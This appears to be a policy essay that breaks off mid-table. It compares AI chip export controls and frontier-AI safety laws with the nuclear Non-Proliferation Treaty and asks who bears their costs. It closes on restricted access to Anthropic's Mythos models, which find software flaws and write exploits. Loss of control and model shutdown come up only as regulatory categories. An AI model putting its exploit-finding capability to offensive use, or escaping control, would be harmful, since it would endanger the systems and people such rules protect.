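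The negotiators knew the Non-Proliferation Treaty was lopsided. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and two articles were meant to provide that balance. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to help the others. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

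Countries have received some help under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including with reactors and cancer treatment. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, and all five recognized nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because of the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow.

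India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff for counting as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb in 1964 and could keep its weapons under the treaty. In 1998, after India had tested again, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". He complained that the treaty protected the countries that had armed early and required all others to trust them.

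Defenders of the treaty reply that countries without nuclear weapons gain security too, because their neighbours also give up the bomb. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, proposed such an agreement at the United Nations in 1958. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, since American promises of protection also persuaded some allies not to build a bomb.

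The reply explains why joining made sense for Ireland, but it applies less well to India, whose most powerful rival was one of the five. It also doesn't show that the terms were fair, because people can gain from an unfair bargain. If nuclear war would devastate everyone, American and Chinese warheads are a concern as well as Indian ones. The exemption for the five therefore needed its own justification, and Article VI supplied one by making the exemption temporary. That justification weakens the longer the five keep their weapons.

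India's first nuclear test also led to an arrangement that is a closer precedent for controls on AI chips. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed what they would sell and on what conditions, without giving buyers a vote. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group allowed India to buy civilian nuclear technology even though India had never joined the NPT. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and did not get one.

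### How many chips may a country have?

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading AI model, and American companies design most of the best ones. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to decide how many each country could buy in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It issued the rule in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency.

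Officials justified the rule by warning that AI models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, strengthen hostile armies and help governments spy on their citizens. They also wrote that national security requires the United States to "maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry". They did not list extinction or loss of human control among the dangers, though they quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". The rule was therefore only partly a survival-first policy, mainly through officials' concern about weapons of mass destruction.

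The AI chip export rule divided countries into three tiers. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the countries in each tier and puts the quota for the middle tier at roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

| Tier | Who was in it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions |
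| Middle | Everyone else, from India and Brazil to Poland and Kenya | A quota for each country for 2025–2027 |
| Bottom | Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and South Sudan | The strict existing controls stayed in place |

The Bureau measured the quota in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each middle-tier country could have 790 million TPP. A government that made security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Data-centre operators that passed a security review could get far more. A buyer who needed less than 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 high-end chips, could use a separate exception described in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department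 Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). The rule put no new limits on using American models over the internet.

No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia was in the top tier, and neither were 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The Bureau chose the top tier by asking whether a government had measures to stop chips from reaching hostile users, and whether companies there would use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy goals the United States shares with its allies. A country that kept all its chips from hostile users could therefore still be excluded because its foreign policy differed from that of the United States.

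Even within the middle tier, equal national quotas would have allowed countries very different numbers of chips per person. Malta, with just over half a million people, could have had about one high-end chip for every 11 inhabitants, and India one for every 29,000. A flat limit makes sense if the purpose was to stop any country from training a leading model, because the danger depends on the size of the cluster, not the country's population. But people use chips for many other purposes, and for those the limit would have restricted Indians far more than Maltese.

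The quotas never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American allies protested. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Renting instead of buying

The same November document added a restriction to address a gap in the rules. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 legal opinion in which the Bureau decided that renting out computing power did not count as an export.

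Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 760 high-end chips, and that linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

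The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau fears that buyers there will pass them on. The requirement does not apply if the buyer's parent company is American, although the exporter must report the sale. If a Malaysian company and a subsidiary of an American company built identical data centres in Kuala Lumpur, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence.

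Chinese developers may feel the effects soon, because operators that miss this deadline and keep serving them risk export restrictions themselves. Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for developing and running the most advanced models. If the new rule slows those companies down, people well beyond China will also lose out, because several of the companies publish models that anyone can download. Users of these models include people in countries without AI companies of their own.

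### Preventing disaster or staying ahead

A government can want to prevent a catastrophe and also want its companies to win, and the US government is open about wanting both. The 2018 law behind the export rules treats American leadership in technology as part of national security, so officials who follow it cannot easily separate the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, likewise mentions threats to national security together with "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

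Outsiders can look for evidence of officials' motives in cases where the two motives call for different rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides the best test. In January 2026 it made it easier to get a license to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, to China. Officials had previously refused such licenses by default. Some of the new conditions concern danger, such as a ban on military use and a duty to screen customers. Others concern supply. The exporter must show that no American customer will wait longer for chips as a result, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users receive.

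| Measure | How it could prevent a disaster | How it helps the United States compete |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas for middle-tier countries (2025) | Fewer large clusters from which hostile users could get computing power | The largest models stay in American and allied hands |
| No new limits on using models online (2025) | Customers can use a model without getting a copy of it | American companies keep their foreign customers |
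| H200 sales to China only if American buyers come first (2026) | Very little, unless an American lead makes the world safer | It protects American supply and the American lead |
| Licences for five more countries, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers (2026) | Washington can punish an American parent company more easily | American companies can expand where local rivals need permission |

Most of these measures serve both purposes, so it is hard to tell from them which mattered more. The supply conditions are different, because delivering chips to American buyers on time does not make a chip in Shanghai any safer. The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company could therefore hope to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Malaysia. It is hard to find a safety reason for this difference,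 since American officials would presumably find it easier to check how the company used the chips in Malaysia.

The best defence of such rules is that an American lead is a safety measure. In 2025 the Bureau argued that a slower spread would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced ones reached the rest of the world. This could be true, but only if the leader uses the time for caution, and the Diffusion Rule did not require American companies to train their models more slowly or more safely at home. A Chinese official could make the same argument for a Chinese lead, so other countries cannot be expected to accept it as a reason for an American one.

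The most convincing evidence of a safety motive would be a rule that also applies to the country that made it. If the US government believed large training runs were dangerous, it would want to inspect those in Texas as well as those in Brazil. Export rules don't cover most domestic training, because it involves no export, although in June 2026 the government did use them to make an American company withdraw two models. It would also help if foreign experts could examine the evidence behind a limit, so that other governments would not have to rely on the word of a country that profits from it.

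The danger can be real even if a government's motives are mixed. If chip controls keep a terrorist from designing a pandemic, they make Brazilians safer whatever American officials intended. Mixed motives still matter because they affect which of the workable rules a government chooses, and how far its assurances can be trusted when nobody else can check them.

### What the limits cost countries with few chips

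A quota of 50,000 chips would hardly have mattered to the poorest countries, because shortages of cables, devices and training would have limited them long before the quota did. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, quotes International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 23% in low-income countries. Closing the gap by 2030 would cost $2.6 to 2.8 trillion.

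The countries in between have the most to lose in the short term. Malaysia's southern state of Johor has the fastest-growing cluster of data centres in South-East Asia, according to the World Bank's *AI's Political Impact* (2026), a chapter of its *World Development Report*. Limits on chips threaten that business. Some people in Johor would not mind, since residents have protested against the pace of construction. People in Brazil and Mexico have also opposed data centres.

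The longer-term question is how much a country must depend on others. More than 80% of the world's people live in developing countries, while a few large economies control the most valuable parts of the AI industry. Free models only partly help, because running them at scale requires either domestic data centres full of imported chips or a contract with a foreign cloud company. The World Bank warns that trying to build everything at home is usually too expensive and often fails to bring independence. A country with its own data centre may still need foreign hardware and software. If many countries try to build everything themselves, they lose the savings that come from a single large market, and small countries lose the most.

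For most countries the Bank recommends something in between, such as buying from several suppliers, using free models and bargaining together. Unpredictable US rules make this harder. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government announced quotas for most of the world, abandoned them, relaxed its policy on sales to China and then restricted five countries that had not been embargoed. A ministry planning a data centre that will take three years to build cannot know which rules will apply when it opens.

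Danish works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, but writes in a personal capacity. The paper's main concern is that these countries will be left behind. Global investment in AI has passed $1.5 trillion but remains concentrated in a few large economies, and Danish fears that the rest will supply data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. Danish also recognises the opposite risk, that governments will adopt AI before they understand it, and asks developing countries to lead in making international rules instead of waiting for others to finish.

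### An interest of their own in safety

Rich and poor countries both have reason to care about catastrophe as well as growth. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that developing countries have especially strong reasons to worry about advanced AI. They describe six dangers. AI could take over work that rich countries now send abroad, such as IT services and telemarketing. It could make wars more destructive, strengthen dictatorships, manipulate people on an unprecedented scale and further marginalize local cultures. Finally, developers do not know how to ensure that the most advanced systems act on good values, and a failure could kill a great many people, possibly everyone.

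They argue that AI would do more harm in these countries because of weaknesses the countries already have. Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, so cheaper and more capable weapons could do more damage there than in a peaceful region. A government with weak courts has fewer ways to stop officials from misusing surveillance. People in these countries would suffer from a disaster they had done almost nothing to cause, since companies in rich countries and China are building the systems.

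This gives a Kenyan a strong reason to want limits on AI, but not clearly a reason to want limits on Kenya. The developers who worry Abungu and colleagues are in California and Beijing, and they ask people who care about the Global South to influence those developers. A chip quota for Nairobi would address the danger only if hostile users might otherwise obtain computing power there. It could also worsen the first of the six dangers, the growing economic gap, which Abungu and colleagues take very seriously.

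Abungu and Danish disagree less than it might seem, since both expect the gains from AI to go mainly to countries that are already rich, and both want developing countries to have more influence. Danish would use that influence largely to make AI serve development, whereas Abungu and colleagues would also try to change how companies build the most powerful systems. A government persuaded by both would support strict limits on the largest training runs everywhere and object to limits that a country imposed only on others.

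### When the referee is also a player

The imaginary parliament that banned large AI models could at least claim to be neutral between the monk and the engineer, because it competed with neither and both could vote it out. No government is in that position towards other governments. When the United States sets the terms on which Malaysia may buy chips, it is also a competitor, and Malaysia cannot vote it out. The United States may make every decision honestly, but Malaysia has good reason to want someone else to review those decisions.

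American officials also have a legal duty to put American interests first, and the people who bear much of the burden cannot vote in American elections. A reason such as "this protects U.S. national security" can justify a rule to Americans of every religion but give an Indonesian little reason to accept it. To justify the rule to her, officials would have to show that it protects Indonesians too. They could probably do so for a rule to keep terrorists from obtaining biological weapons, but it would be much harder for a rule about who gets chips first.

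Defenders of the controls argue that these are American products, that nobody is entitled to buy them, and that the seller of a dangerous product need not treat all buyers alike. This argument has some force, because refusing to sell something is usually less serious than taking it away or bombing the factory. But the controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government often restricts what foreigners may sell to each other. Many of the minerals in these chips come from developing countries, which rarely have the processing industry that would give them bargaining power. Countries that do have such power can respond with export controls of their own, as China has done with rare earths and the technology to process them.

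Signing up voluntarily does not fully solve the problem either. In 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement on secure supply chains for AI. The World Bank points out that the signatories tend to rely on America for defence and trade much more than America relies on them, and that such dependence can influence a government's choice without any threat. Singapore signed, and in November 2026 the Bureau introduced new licence requirements for it and four other countries.

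Most of this unfairness is an uneven effect between groups, since Malaysians lose because of their nationality, not their beliefs about what makes life worth living. Neutrality between conceptions of the good becomes relevant when a rule-maker prefers countries that share its ideals. The Diffusion Rule partly did this, since one consideration was whether companies would advance American and allied interests. The concern about mass surveillance behind the rule is easier to defend as a matter of basic rights.

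### What other countries could get in return

**Shared computing** would let people use powerful chips without letting their country build a large cluster of its own. The nuclear precedent is a reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan for members whose suppliers cut them off. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and members have less reason to build one if they can rely on the reserve. An international data centre could work similarly, with staff who checked that no customer was secretly training a banned model. Economies of scale would also make it cheaper than a separate data centre for each country.

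Whoever controls a data center can cut off its remote customers, and the November rule shows how quickly a government can restrict remote access. To guard against this, customers would need data centers in several countries and a guarantee that only a technical body could cut them off, and only for safety reasons that it had to publish.

**Benefit-sharing** means giving countries that accept limits on AI part of the gains from it, as money or as services such as medical models. This suits the poorest countries better, because they could spend the money on electricity and internet access, which they need more than chips. But the sums would have to be large. A 1% levy on the $1.5 trillion already invested in AI would raise $15 billion, less than 1% of the cost of closing the digital divide. Governments would also have to keep paying after the other side had given up its bargaining power. Without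 a deadline or penalty, they could break that promise, as happened with the disarmament pledge in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

**A vote on the rules** would most help countries that want influence as well as compensation. But a majority might relax a necessary limit, or many small states might outvote most of the world's population. To reduce the danger, experts could set the technical limits, and all members could vote on who must observe them, what countries that lose out receive and when the arrangement ends.

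The NPT once gave its weaker members a vote on how long it would last. Negotiators could not agree to make the treaty permanent, so they provided for a conference after 25 years, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons used this vote to obtain promises, including promises to finish a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996 and to work towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. They then agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The weaker members can no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse, and they cannot amend it without the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

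A vote every ten years on whether to renew the unequal terms would have kept up the pressure, but at some risk to the treaty. Countries affected by American chip rules have no such vote. Like any company or member of the public, they can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and American officials will decide what to do with the comments.

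## Safety laws for the largest AI developers: who is covered and who pays

American export rules do little to control the models that American companies train at home. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address those models directly, and the European Union has rules for any company that offers a powerful model in Europe. These laws require much less than MIRI's treaty would. In the three states, a company may use a hundred times more computation than the treaty's limit and only has to tell the state who it is and how it manages the danger. Each law places its heaviest duties on a few companies, and critics suspect that the largest of them benefit.

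### Four laws and their thresholds

California's legislators justified SB 53 by citing concern about "catastrophic risks" such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same definition.

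Almost anyone could share this reason, although it concerns disasters much smaller than extinction. Politicians also had other aims. California's findings mention competition and public trust, and the Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, spoke of "responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The EU's AI Act has the broadest purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while building a single European market for AI.

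The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the unit of computation in MIRI's treaty. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable. The states set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and impose the full set of duties only on companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

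| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Largest fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever their revenue | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
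| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; register and share the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in New York | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order changes. Amendments in 2026 delayed many of the Act's rules on other kinds of AI but left those for the largest models unchanged, according to the National Law Review. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

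In the three states, developers that cross the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses. They must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois they must protect whistleblowers. However, the fines for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers.

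### What the two lines measure

Like Patten's lacrosse tax, the rule is formally the same for everybody, since any company that trains a big enough model and earns enough money has the same duties. The computing threshold is easier to defend than the tax, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable and therefore more dangerous. The revenue threshold is instead justified by which companies can afford the duties. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

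The revenue threshold fits that purpose imperfectly. If a company earning $400 million and one earning $600 million train equally capable models, the public faces the same danger from both, but only the second must publish a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

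Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability to pay. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell would count as small. New York's original bill would have covered such a laboratory. It defined a large developer partly by whether the company had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law uses revenue instead. A small company that belongs to a large one still counts as large, because the states count the whole group's revenue.

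Some exemptions have little to do with danger or money. All three states exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, a real counterpart to the exemption for military laboratories that the imaginary parliament considered. New York also exempts academic research at the state's own universities. Few universities could afford to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so this probably makes little practical difference. But such a model would be no safer than a company's, so the reason to exempt it would be the value of research, much as New York's pandemic exemptions were based partly on the value of keeping factories open.

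Fixed thresholds also cover more companies over time. Tech Jacks Solutions cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the number of models above the EU's threshold has more than doubled since the original compliance guidance. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

### The charge that safety laws protect big companies

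A company can gain from a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

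The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made a related argument against a draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at $100 million in computing costs. Its letter, reproduced in California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), warned that writing plans for hypothetical risks would be a "heavy administrative burden" for start-ups. The bill's sponsors answered that SB 53 would put "no burden on smaller companies". The final law does put a small burden on some of them, but a start-up that crosses its computing threshold is unlikely to be financially fragile, since the sponsors estimate that companies at that level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

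The sponsors' defence of the law also supports a better argument against it. They said the requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. If so, the law costs the established companies very little, while the next company to reach $500 million in revenue must set up everything at once. Its framework must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which the largest companies will have influenced most. A company just below the threshold does not have to publish a framework, but its customers may ask why it has not published one when its competitors have.

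Audits could add to the difficulty. Illinois requires an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If qualified auditors are still scarce in 2028, the biggest developers will find it easiest to hire them.

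Safety laws could be a more serious problem for developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A closed developer, which runs its model only on its own servers, can watch for misuse, suspend users and withdraw the model, but an open-weight developer can do none of this for copies other people have downloaded. SB 53's disclosure rules are no great obstacle, because an open-weight developer can write a safety framework as well as anyone. But SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to install shutdown mechanisms and forbidden them to release models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Rules like these might require only a little engineering from a closed developer but prevent an open-weight developer from releasing its best model. Since the veto, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said that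 her state could require a "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

If published weights are more dangerous because nobody can recall them, it is fair to put a heavier burden on the companies that publish them, even if their competitors welcome it. If the extra danger is small, the same rule mainly removes competition. A legislature should therefore seek evidence about the danger from someone other than the companies that sell access to closed models.

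### What the companies lobbied for

Most of the industry's lobbying opposed strict laws, which is not what one would expect if the largest companies had wanted such laws to hold back their rivals. SB 53's registered opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report, according to a California Legislature analysis.

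New York's law followed a similar path. The legislature's version would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the final version reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul said the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes partly to pressure from the technology industry. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly.

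Anthropic, the main exception, endorsed SB 53 shortly before the bill passed. The endorsement fits Sacks's accusation, but it also fits the company's long-standing claim to take catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of the state's own.

This record makes it hard to believe that the biggest companies designed these laws to crush small ones. It fits better with a more modest self-interest, since companies that cannot prevent regulation often prefer one mild rule to many strict ones. The three state laws are now so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard". Such a rule hurts small competitors only if it costs them more than it costs the companies that asked for it.

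### A fixed cost for two companies

The California Senate's analysis of SB 53 estimates the state's costs but not developers' costs. The state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. For illustration, the table assumes that a developer needs a team of the same size to comply. It compares a company at the revenue threshold with one a hundred times larger, and treats a euro as equal to a dollar.

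| Cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance team at $2 million a year | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| Largest first fine in New York or Illinois, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Largest EU fine | 3% (€15 million) | 3% (€1.5 billion) |

The fixed cost takes up a hundred times more of the smaller company's revenue, but the share is still small. The cost equals 1% of a $200 million training run, so it probably would not stop anyone from entering the market. If audits, lawyers and extra testing raised it to $20 million, it would take 0.04% of the larger company's revenue and 4% of the smaller company's, which could be more than the smaller company's profit.

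The law costs nothing extra to a company that would have spent the money anyway, so who pays depends on the baseline. Every large developer pays compared with a world in which nobody manages catastrophic risk, but if the baseline is what the leading companies already did, the newcomer may pay nearly all of the extra cost.

From 2027, New York and Illinois will also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering their laws. The Illinois statute does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, which could greatly affect what a smaller company pays. Suppose a regulator needs $2 million a year from five companies, one with revenue of $500 million and four with $50 billion each. If they split the bill equally, each pays $400,000. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the small company pays about $5,000 and each of the others about $499,000.

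The table also shows why small fines can be unfair in the other direction. A $1 million fine might worry a company at the threshold, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes and spends more on its compliance team each year. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so it is proportionally the same for all of them. Below that level, the maximum is a flat €15 million, which would be 30% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €50 million.

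### What nobody can measure yet

It is too early to know how these laws affect competition. California's has been in force for eleven months, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four. New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's first official summary of critical incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. None has to cover market shares, and the federal government may override the state laws before anyone has enough data to study them.

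The best evidence comes from a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with technology services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

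This supports the worry that regulation can help large companies without anyone intending it. But the privacy rules applied to suppliers of all sizes, whereas the three American states spare small developers most of the cost. The precedent is therefore more worrying for the EU's AI rules, which have no revenue threshold, than for SB 53. Researchers could test this by comparing how many companies train models just above and just below each threshold, and by checking whether start-ups sell themselves to larger companies as their revenue approaches $500 million.

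### Can unequal treatment be fairer?

These laws barely interfere with anyone's conception of the good. An engineer who lives to build new minds can keep building them, though her employer has to publish some documents. The laws affect companies unevenly, but identical treatment would be less fair, because a fixed cost takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue. Few people object to an income tax on the grounds that the rich pay more. Asking more of a company with $50 billion is fair for similar reasons, and also because its models are likely to reach more people.

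However, an exemption leaves the public less protected, and a dangerous model is no safer because its developer has little money. A better design would use the computing threshold to determine who must manage catastrophic risk, and revenue only to determine who pays. Every developer above the threshold would write a framework and accept an audit. The state would cover most of the small developers' costs with fees charged to large developers in proportion to their revenue. New York and Illinois will charge large developers fees from 2027, but only to fund the states' own administrative costs.

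CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California has planned for researchers and start-ups, is a small step towards helping smaller developers. It would lower the cost of building models but not of making them safe, and it depends on separate funding from the legislature.

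## Restricted access to the most capable models: who gets the defensive tools

The American state laws require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, but developers mostly decide who may use their models. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

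Anthropic restricts Mythos because people could use it to carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Almost everyone can share that reason. But the restriction can also leave people more exposed to the danger it is meant to prevent. If a model finds a weakness in a bank's software, whoever has the model can rob the bank or repair the software.

### Finding the flaw first

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take over a computer or steal data. Finding these security flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them, used to require rare skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at both than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.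 One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

The programmers responsible repaired these flaws before Anthropic described them. A criminal who used the model first could have found them just as easily. So early access protects defenders, and its value depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The table shows how much time that forecast would have left each group of defenders.

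| Group | Access opened | Head start if attackers catch up in December 2026 | Head start if they catch up in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners | April 2026 | 8 months | 14 months |
| About 150 added partners | June 2026 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Successful applicants to a new programme | October 2026 | 2 months | 8 months |

Suppose an organisation needs four months to check and repair its software. If attackers catch up in December, the first two groups finish in time, but the October applicants are exposed for two months. These head starts are upper limits, because new partners first had to meet security requirements and a US government order withdrew Anthropic's newest models for part of June. The earlier date for attackers catching up may have been realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists scores on simulated attacks of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber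 and 61.7% for September's Mythos 5.1, although each company used its own tasks.

In biology, early access mainly speeds up research. Doctors use modified viruses to carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos 5, the June version, was better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

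The evidence of danger is weaker for biology than for software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But graders have never given a report from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next threshold for biological danger, and Mowshowitz agreed.

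### From invitations to applications

Anthropic named eleven outside partners in April, all of them American. They included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and one non-profit, the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but most other outsiders had to wait for an invitation.

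The June expansion reached more than 15 countries and added power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its partners numbered about 200, at most one-thousandth of that total.

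In October Anthropic opened its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has published rules. Its three tiers cover Mythos and some of the company's cheaper models.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
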